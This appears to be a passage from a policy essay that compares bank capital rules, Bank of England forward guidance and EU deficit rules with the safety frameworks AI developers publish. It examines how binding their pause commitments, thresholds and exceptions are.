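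The rule took effect too late because capital is a lagging measure. A bank's loans go bad before it records the losses that reduce its capital. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after spending two quarters or less in the three lowest categories. In 40 percent of cases, the bank had skipped the undercapitalized category and was already significantly or critically undercapitalized when the procedure began, so it missed the early steps of a process that was supposed to become gradually stricter.

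Other measures gave more warning. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1 percent at healthy banks. The banks that failed also had fewer assets they could sell quickly and concentrated their lending in fewer sectors. GAO combined several such indicators in a statistical model. Using data from early 2008, GAO estimated that the average chance of failure within a year was about 20 percent for the banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

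### Why discretion did not fill the gap

Supervisors could have acted on these signs without waiting for capital to fall. They often knew about the problems, since 82.5 percent of the 252 failed banks GAO checked had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time between going on the list and failing was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28 percent faced none until the last 90. Supervisors acted sooner later in the crisis, and the share of banks that faced no action until the last 180 days fell to about 22 percent.

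The inspectors general found that supervisors usually imposed formal measures before a bank became undercapitalized, but only after its finances had begun to decline. As in the 1980s, supervisors had found it hard to restrain banks whose risky lending was still profitable. Most also made little use of section 39, preferring other tools that they considered equally effective and more flexible. The exception was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and used section 39 to demand compliance plans from 21 institutions.

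The contrast between the two rules is some of the best evidence on discretion in this area, because the same officials applied both to the same banks in the same crisis. They acted when a bank crossed a fixed capital line, but often waited when they had to decide whether bad loans or weak management justified action. The comparison is imperfect because supervisors can read a capital ratio off a bank's accounts but need judgment to identify weak management, so some delay might have occurred under any wording.

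GAO recommended that supervisors consider adding earlier triggers. The FDIC replied that these seemed to carry a greater risk of unintended consequences. Supervisors had tried in the 1990s to include concentrated lending in the capital rules, but could not find a reliable enough measure of it. The 29 specialists GAO surveyed were also divided over how strict the system should be. Twenty-three wanted to change it, but six ranked more flexible restrictions among their top three options and three ranked tougher ones.

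An early trigger also catches healthy banks. If GAO's estimate of 20 percent was accurate, about four out of five banks with that level of risk would have survived the year anyway. Suppose that restricting a bank early costs $1 million and, if the bank would otherwise have failed, halves a $20 million loss. Restricting five such banks then costs $5 million and saves $10 million on average. If the restrictions cost $4 million per bank, the policy costs $20 million and still saves only $10 million. An early trigger therefore works best with a mild response that can become stricter if the signs get worse. An AI developer could similarly respond to the first worrying test with more testing and tighter security, and pause only if it finds stronger evidence.

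GAO's figures do not prove the capital rule was useless. Banks that trigger it are already in serious trouble, so many would fail under any system. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the crisis had influenced the results, since banks could hardly raise new capital at the time. GAO replied that a crisis is when such a rule matters most. The comparison also misses any benefit from deterrence. FDIC officials said banks often hold more capital than required to avoid coming near the triggers, and banks that stayed safe for this reason are not among the 569.

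Supervisors also used emergency powers to help some large banks because they thought the failure of those banks would damage confidence in the whole banking system. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks are more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. The exception may have prevented a worse crisis, but it applied to the banks whose failure would have done the most damage. An AI framework that excuses a developer whenever a pause would be very expensive might likewise excuse the leading developer most often.

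### The Bank of England's 7 percent

A central bank that has cut interest rates as far as it thinks practical can still try to influence people's expectations. If firms and households believe that rates will stay low, they may borrow and spend more now. In theory, the bank could go further and promise to keep rates low for longer than it would normally want to. People would then expect more inflation later, which would encourage them to spend sooner. But once the economy recovered, the bank would be tempted to break its promise and raise rates to control inflation. This is the same time inconsistency as in Barro and Gordon's model, except that here the bank promises more inflation than it will later want.

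In August 2013, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise Bank Rate, its main interest rate, at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Until then, it also did not intend to reduce the stock of government bonds it had bought to support the economy. Unemployment was 7.8 percent at the time, Bank Rate had been 0.5 percent for more than four years, and inflation had been above the 2 percent target for most of the time since 2007. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains how the committee chose the threshold and its exceptions.

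The committee preferred unemployment to economic growth partly because statisticians rarely revise unemployment figures by much. First estimates since 1993 had shown annual growth rising above 3 percent four times, but revisions removed two of those rises within six months. The data available in 2013 showed five such rises, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A rule based on growth could therefore have required the Bank to act on a rise that revisions later erased.

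The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) set out three conditions, called knockouts, any of which would end the guidance. The first applied if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 percent. The second applied if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored". The third applied if the Financial Policy Committee, a separate committee of the Bank, judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

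Two of the three exceptions therefore depended on the judgment of the committee that had given the guidance. The inflation exception set a numerical threshold, but it applied to the committee's own forecast. The exception for expectations had no numerical threshold, although the committee promised to consult a wide range of outside indicators. A different committee would decide whether the financial stability exception applied, and its judgment would be public.

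### Whether the 7 percent threshold was meant to bind

The Bank of England said that reaching 7 percent would not automatically lead to a higher rate. It treated the figure as a threshold, at which the committee would reconsider its policy and might leave the rate alone, rather than a trigger, which would have required an immediate rise. The committee rejected triggers for all indicators because it held that no single measure can summarise the economy. The Bank's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013), the news release that announced the policy, also ruled out any presumption that meeting an exception would lead to an immediate increase.

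The guidance therefore committed the Bank, at most, to leaving the rate alone while unemployment was above 7 percent. Even that was only an intention, and the committee still voted on the rate every month. The Bank also did not claim to promise lower rates than it would otherwise have chosen. It said it wanted to explain how it weighed inflation against recovery, reduce uncertainty about future rates, and learn how far the economy could grow without causing inflation. The Bank was mostly describing what it expected to want anyway, so it had little need of a binding rule to keep it from changing course.

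Some readers took the guidance to be firmer than it was. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent budget forecaster, summarised it in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) as a statement that the Bank "will not consider raising" the rate until unemployment reached 7 percent, although it also listed the exceptions. City AM's newspaper report *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* replaced the economic condition with a date. The Bank had decided against giving a date because people might think it had broken its word if the economy changed and the date moved.

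Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast and was 7.1 percent in the official figures published in January 2014. The Bank replaced the guidance in February, as Economics Online's *Forward guidance* also records. It now said it wanted to use up more of the economy's spare capacity before raising rates, and that any rises would be gradual. Official unemployment fell below 7 percent in figures published that April. Bank Rate did not change until August 2016, when the Bank cut it.

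A trigger would have forced the Bank to raise rates in the spring of 2014, which would probably have been a mistake, since inflation fell to about zero the following year. The fall in unemployment was also partly misleading, because productivity was so weak that even modest growth created many jobs. The committee had chosen a threshold partly because it foresaw this possibility. The episode shows why an institution making a commitment may want discretion when it doubts its own indicator.

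The Bank of England also acknowledged from the start that discretion made the committee's actions harder to predict, so a threshold might influence people less than a trigger would. It accepted this drawback while the economy was so hard to read. The Bank had promised only to reconsider, so it would be unfair to call the change of February 2014 a broken promise. But an AI framework that used thresholds in the Bank's sense, requiring the developer only to reconsider on reaching one, would give regulators very little to rely on. Regulators cannot tell from the word "threshold" alone whether a framework uses it in this sense or commits the developer to act.

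### Europe's 3 percent

Governments are often tempted to spend before an election and leave the debt to their successors. Countries that share a currency have another reason to borrow too much, because the other members can bear part of the damage and may have to rescue a government that cannot pay. The EU's deficit rules therefore address both time inconsistency and a collective action problem.

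The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set reference values of 3 percent of a country's annual output for its budget deficit and 60 percent for its debt. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines for correcting an excessive deficit and fines for euro members that failed to do so. The European Commission monitors the figures and recommends action, but the Council takes the main decisions. National finance ministers vote there, and a minister who votes on another country's deficit may later need that country's vote on their own.

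The original exception for a severe downturn was fairly narrow. A country normally qualified if its output had fallen by at least 2 percent in a year, although it could argue its case after a smaller fall. The ministers' vote left more room for discretion, because a Commission recommendation had no force until enough ministers supported it.

This mattered in November 2003, when France and Germany had both exceeded the limit and the Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions. Too few ministers voted for it, and the Council suspended the procedures against both countries. The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled that decision in July 2004 because the ministers had not followed the treaty's procedure. But the court would not overturn their failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations. It could require them to follow the procedure if they acted,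 but it could not make them vote for sanctions.

In 2005, governments rewrote the rules so that any year of negative growth, or a long period of very slow growth, could count as a severe downturn. Ministers also had to consider a wide range of "other relevant factors", and countries could get more time to correct a deficit. Defenders of the reform had a reasonable case, because forcing a government to cut spending in a slump can make the slump worse. But the reform came soon after two of the largest members had escaped the next step towards sanctions, so it was hard to tell how much of it was better economics and how much was a concession to powerful governments.

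After the euro crisis, a 2011 reform tried to make enforcement harder to block by letting some fines take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. In 2016, the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to correct their deficits, which should have led to a fine. The Commission proposed fines of zero, and the Council agreed. By the end of 2025, no government had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The deficit limit may still have restrained governments that wanted to avoid criticism from Brussels or alarm in the bond market, so the absence of fines does not show how well governments complied.

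The 2011 reform also introduced a general escape clause for a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The EU first activated it in March 2020, when the pandemic had shut down much of the economy and the emergency was beyond serious dispute. The Commission had planned to end the exception after 2022, but extended it through 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Since a further reform in 2024, a country can ask for its own escape clause if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances. In March 2025, the Commission invited governments to use this clause for defence, allowing extra spending of up to 1.5 percent of output a year until 2028. The Council approved it for 15 countries that July. The threat from Russia was real and outside their control, but higher defence spending may last for decades, whereas an escape clause is meant to end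 with the emergency. The clause also gives governments a reason to label other spending, such as roads and bridges, as defence.

### How the cases compare on the conditions for a workable exception

An exception weakens a commitment least when outsiders can check the circumstances that trigger it, using it leaves whoever made the commitment worse off, someone else decides whether it applies, and the commitment takes time to amend. None of the three rules meets all four conditions.

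| Condition | US capital rule | Bank of England guidance | EU deficit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the circumstances | Yes for capital ratios, much less for a threat to the banking system | Yes for unemployment, only partly for the exceptions | Yes for deficits and falls in output, less for "other relevant factors" |
| Using an exception has a cost | Some, since inspectors general must review failures that cause large losses | None beyond possible damage to the Bank's reputation | Little in practice |
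| Somebody else judges | Yes, since supervisors judge the banks and auditors check the supervisors | Only for the financial stability exception | Yes, but the judges are fellow governments |
| Amendments take time | Yes for the law, less for the capital levels that supervisors set | No | Yes, since a reform needs agreement among governments |

The US capital rule comes closest to meeting the four conditions, and officials mostly did what it required. It still failed to prevent large losses because it relied on a measure that changed too late. The conditions make a promise more likely to be kept, but they cannot correct a badly chosen trigger. An AI company could follow a strict rule and still cause harm if the rule were triggered only by evidence that appears after release, such as reports of misuse.

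The EU's experience shows that the choice of outside judge matters a lot. The ministers were independent of the government whose deficit they judged, but shared its interest in lenient treatment. A panel of AI companies reviewing each other's threshold findings might have the same weakness. Enforcement would be even harder against the largest members, whose cooperation the others need most. Outside judges therefore need some protection from the parties they judge.

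The Bank of England case is the closest to a voluntary safety framework, because one committee wrote the guidance, interpreted most of the exceptions and could replace the text at any monthly meeting. But the comparison makes the frameworks look more reliable than they are, because the Bank had a legal duty to pursue the government's inflation target and its committee members, unlike an AI developer, had no commercial interest in the outcome.

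Outside enforcement is also much weaker for AI. US supervisors could dismiss a bank's directors or close the bank, and the law specified when they should. The EU had at least a commission and a court independent of national governments. Nobody has comparable powers over an AI developer under a voluntary framework. Evidence that supervisors followed a strict rule in the 2008 crisis therefore does not show that a company would follow an equally strict rule it wrote for itself.

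All three rules also used indicators that governments had measured for decades. GAO could test its warning signs against nearly 300 failed banks, using financial ratios that researchers had already linked to failures in earlier crises. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check whether a biology test predicts real danger. This lack of evidence is a reason to leave room for revising the tests, as the Bank did with its threshold, but it also makes unwelcome results easier for developers to dismiss.

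Mistakes were also easier to repair. The US deposit insurance fund was back above zero by mid-2011, less than two years after its lowest point, and Congress could use the auditors' findings to improve the system before the next crisis. If an AI developer discovered that its trigger was too late only after somebody had used its model to release a pathogen, it could improve its framework but not undo the release.

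## What the published frameworks actually commit developers to

An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability has to consult a framework it wrote itself, whereas a US supervisor in 2008 could look up in a statute what to do about a bank whose capital had fallen below 2 percent. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, which differ a good deal in how much they decide in advance.

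### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the decisions. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, for not mentioning the matter, to 100 percent, for meeting the highest standard. A promise that a company "may" do something earned less than a promise that it will. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

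| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

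Anthropic had the highest overall score and Cohere, at 8 percent, the lowest. A company could reach 54 percent, three times the median, by copying the best clause on each point from the twelve companies' published frameworks. This gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt the risk committees and internal audits used in banking. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suspect that good methods may not exist yet.

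That 54 percent may overstate what a leading developer would find easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are far from any threshold can promise strict measures without expecting to need them soon. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24 percent.

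The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company can outscore a careful one by publishing a more thorough document. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its test results despite having committed to share them. They also checked whether a framework contains a given element, so a threshold set far too high can still earn a good mark. Rankings that count conduct give different results. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues put the two almost level.

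An overall score is also a poor measure of discretion. Amazon got the highest mark for securing its models partly because it named its encryption standards, but outsiders can't tell from those standards when it would withhold a model. Discretionary wording lowers a score by design, so the low scores are evidence that such wording is common, but not that it does any harm.

### Promises to stop

One of the 65 criteria bears directly on if-then commitments. It measures whether the developer has a clear policy of halting development until the required safeguards are ready. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 25 percent or less on it. The other four, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, all scored 50 percent, although their promises differ widely. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its highest threshold, but doesn't say whether it would also withdraw a model already in use. xAI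 wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A regulator can learn much more from OpenAI's sentence than from xAI's, and the equal scores don't reflect this.

Simply counting clauses can be even more misleading. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frameworks from the same twelve companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found conditions for halting development in eight of them. At most four of those eight scored above 25 percent when Stelling and colleagues assessed how clear and binding the policy was.

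The companies were more forthcoming about who makes the decision, but often did not say what would oblige that person to stop. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

No company has stated how much risk it will accept. A complete statement would combine the size of a harm with its probability, such as less than a 1 percent chance each year of damage above $500 million. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures for misuse are more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such a harm is too high. One executive might estimate a 1 in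 20 chance that a release will kill thousands of people, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, yet both could call the risk acceptable without contradicting the text.

The frameworks are equally vague about when safeguards are good enough. A developer could promise, for example, that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help will succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable standard of this kind in any of the twelve documents.

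### Revisions that loosened the text

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both revisions weakened some promises. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside specialists attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Under the August version, xAI "may" give outside specialists fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

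Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept the word "substantially" but dropped the figure. The company had promised to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through new adversarial tests and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

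These are only two companies, and a company can tighten its practice while simplifying its public text. The old figures may also have been wrong. Stelling and colleagues mainly object that neither company published its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell a correction from a retreat. In contrast, when Anthropic removed its promise in 2026 to pause unilaterally, it explained its reasons at length.

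Google DeepMind later revised its framework in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 in September and added a note on version 3.1 the following April. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now tracks some risks at an earlier level, where they are significant but not yet critical, and responds in proportion. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protections against insiders and well-funded criminals. The earlier level resembles the early trigger with a mild response that could have helped bank supervisors before 2008, although the company still decides what counts as proportionate.

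### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare

Even a developer that keeps its commitments may have committed to much less than its rival. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's describes the result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Companies also tend to use private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed either threshold. A company with the weaker trigger can release models sooner while claiming to be just as safe, which puts pressure on the others to follow.

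Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would measure in the same way, while remaining free to be stricter. For misuse, they would compare models by expected harm. For each kind of attack, this is

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, it would fall to $5 million, whereas publishing the weights could push it above $25 million.

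The formula's inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1 percent might therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They chose many of the other values for illustration. For biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number, and for automated AI research they used the measured pace of AI progress instead of expected harm.

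A common threshold would limit companies' discretion in defining danger. It would do much less to limit their discretion in deciding whether the threshold had been met if each company still ran its own tests, so the proposal also specifies the evidence an outside auditor would need.

### Four frameworks clause by clause

The table sorts wording from four frameworks by the five places where discretion can enter. The OpenAI wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the 2025 Meta and xAI frameworks comes from quotations or descriptions by Stelling and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues.

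| Where judgment enters | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Over one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse |
| Threshold finding | "Holistic judgment" | Company assesses risk "holistically" | Outside experts take part "where relevant" | Company decides whether risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
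| Response | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk, or halt development at the highest level | "Iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" | Reduce risk to "moderate levels", or stop development | "May" shut the system down temporarily |
| Exceptions | Lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Company may weigh added risk relative to competitors | A rival's equal model can keep the threshold from applying | "May" already leaves the company free |
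| Amendment | "Living document" | Review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Updates based on observing released models | "Would" became "may" within six months |

Of the four frameworks, OpenAI's gives the most detail on how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score that would suggest a crossing. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results, but they only inform its judgment. The group can also consider how reliable the tests were or ask for more research. It can therefore act on a danger that the tests missed, but it can also discount a score it doesn't like.

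The required response leaves OpenAI more discretion. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns that the list is not a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticises the framework for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". That seems too harsh for the highest threshold, Critical, where the required response is to halt. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes. The framework separately requires those safeguards to be adequate during development, but OpenAI judges whether they are.

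OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject their advice and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is an internal check, and it gives outsiders no way to verify the result.

### When one firm's standard depends on another's

Under a competitor clause in version 2, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that last claim.

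The clause does fairly well on one of the four conditions for a workable exception and poorly on the rest:

- Outsiders can partly check the circumstances. They can see that a rival has released a powerful model, but few of them can tell how good its safeguards are.
- The public acknowledgement gives the clause an invocation cost. It is probably a modest one, because the announcement would mostly draw attention to the rival's failings, unlike the admission of danger that METR proposed in 2023.
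- OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, subject to its own board.
- OpenAI can amend the clause without any waiting period.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a careless rival releases a model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, a large loss, but not to 40. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all fall to just above the least careful one, so one reckless company could set the approximate standard for the whole industry.

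A comparison of added risk has no such floor unless its author sets one. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each accepts a 5 percent increase over the risk the others have already created. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by about 28 percent.

OpenAI may be able to relax its safeguards without using its competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models and the public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply the clause's three requirements to this ordinary assessment, so a rival's carelessness could lower what OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. A developer looking for the easiest way to relax its safeguards would prefer this route to the official exception, much as governments preferred antidumping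 duties to the trade escape clause.

Meta's threshold depends on what rivals have released. Its framework requires Meta to act when a model "would uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, such as the automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network. If a rival has already released a model that can do this, Meta's model may not be unique and so may not reach the threshold. Meta then doesn't need to invoke an exception or acknowledge anything. Suppose Meta has stopped work on a dangerous model, and each of five rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a similar one within six months. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent, and that release could end Meta's obligation even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

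These comparisons have a reasonable purpose. If anyone can download a model that helps make a weapon, withholding a second such model may protect very few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. But a second model can still add danger if it is more reliable, easier to use or available to many more people.

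A developer can also measure a capability against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't change that threshold. It can affect only OpenAI's response, and the competitor clause at least requires OpenAI to announce any change.

### When the law enforces a developer's own text

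California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

A fine can give a promise commitment value if somebody can show that the developer broke it. In the earlier example, the developer lost 3 in reputation by breaking the promise and would have lost 5 by pausing, so it continued, and outsiders did not believe the promise. Suppose a law adds a fine of 4. If the clause is clear enough that a court would find a violation nine times out of ten, the expected fine is 3.6. The developer would now lose 6.6 by breaking the promise, so it pauses, and the promise is worth 5.5. If the wording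 is so loose that a court would find a violation only one time in ten, the expected fine is 0.4. The developer then loses only 3.4 by continuing, so the promise is still worth nothing.

A $1 million fine would probably cost a leading developer much less than delaying a major model. An official finding of a violation might matter more, because it would damage the company's reputation and make the accusation harder to dismiss as a matter of interpretation. But a court can't easily make that finding against a company that promised to take "appropriate" steps and took some.

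Enforcement also gives companies a reason to be careful about which promises they put in the document the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive.

OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company designates this document as its framework under the California law, and it is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond current law.

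The two documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words but attach different duties to it. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. That document also allows OpenAI to approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not explicitly require OpenAI to stop development when the risk is unacceptable. The stricter promise appears only in the voluntary text. A lawyer might argue that the law covers this promise anyway, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

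There are innocent reasons for keeping the documents separate. The laws define dangerous models partly by the computing power used to train them, and OpenAI wants its own policy to cover risks outside those definitions. The legal document is also stricter in some respects. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm, while the Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and OpenAI must publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days.

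Verb tense can determine whether a sentence commits a developer to anything. OpenAI writes that, out of caution, "we have treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when it could not rule this out. That describes past decisions. If OpenAI had written that it *will* treat models this way, an unclear test result would count as a crossed threshold, and the company could not use the uncertainty as an excuse.

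### Vagueness as a first draft

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague commitments as an early stage of something better. He argued that AI companies should develop risk management the way software companies often develop products, by releasing a simple version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. His reason was that mature risk management took decades in other industries and AI may become dangerous much sooner. Nobody can study accidents involving models that don't exist yet. He thought the likely alternative to a vague commitment was no commitment until the science had settled.

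Karnofsky wanted critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions, instead of holding the frameworks to an absolute standard of rigour. He acknowledged that there had been few public revisions so far. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

His argument explains well why the first frameworks were vague. It would be unfair to fault a company for not knowing in 2023 which biology test best predicts real danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. Such wording worries them more in a document that regulators and the public are supposed to use to hold the company to account, and laws such as SB 53 increasingly give frameworks that role.

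Iteration improves a commitment only if the company can discover that an earlier version was wrong. If a developer sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate and experts later find that a much smaller increase is dangerous, everyone can see that the threshold should be lower. A threshold of "meaningful" assistance is consistent with almost any result, so the company learns less from it. The 2025 revisions show that iteration can also make a commitment vaguer. Removing a number may be right if the number was bad, but a company that follows Karnofsky's approach would explain what was wrong with it and how it plans to find a better one.

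Companies are also less limited to a choice between vague commitments and none than they were in 2024. The combined score of 54 percent comes entirely from clauses that companies have already published, so a company could copy at least some of the precision its own framework lacks. A company that doesn't know which safeguards will work can still make specific commitments, such as naming the person who judges them, publishing the results and giving a month's notice before it changes the rules.

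The defence also depends on developers having time to revise their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. It also said that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported as a rewrite in progress. A software company can repair a weak first version after its customers complain, but a developer still drafting its response when the capability arrives has to write the rule when it has the most to lose from a strict one.

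Karnofsky suggested that laws could require certain features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. A developer could then keep revising its tests and safeguards while someone else checked its threshold findings. The auditor would still need a standard to apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that the right executive had signed the decision to release a model, but would not judge whether the model was safe.

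## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, the company committed to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. By the ninth, it promised to delay its work in only two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

| Version | Effective | Change to the pause commitment or its trigger | Exception |
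|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready at a threshold | "Extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An argument replaces preset tests | A rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more duty to define the next safety level in advance | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | As in 2.0 |
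| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful | None, since the promise is already conditional |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and redefines its main threshold twice | As in 3.0 |

### Two exceptions from 2023

The "extreme emergency" exception in version 1.0 was narrow. In the example that Williams and Freund quote, a "bad actor" had to be behaving recklessly and AI itself had to be helpful in the defence. An ordinary commercial race, even a close one, would not have qualified.

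A week later, METR proposed an escape clause that covered more situations but would have been much harder to use. A developer could continue if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including an intensive campaign for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would also have to say that the catastrophic risks were immediate and included risks from its own models, and keep working with governments on limits that would apply to all developers, including itself.

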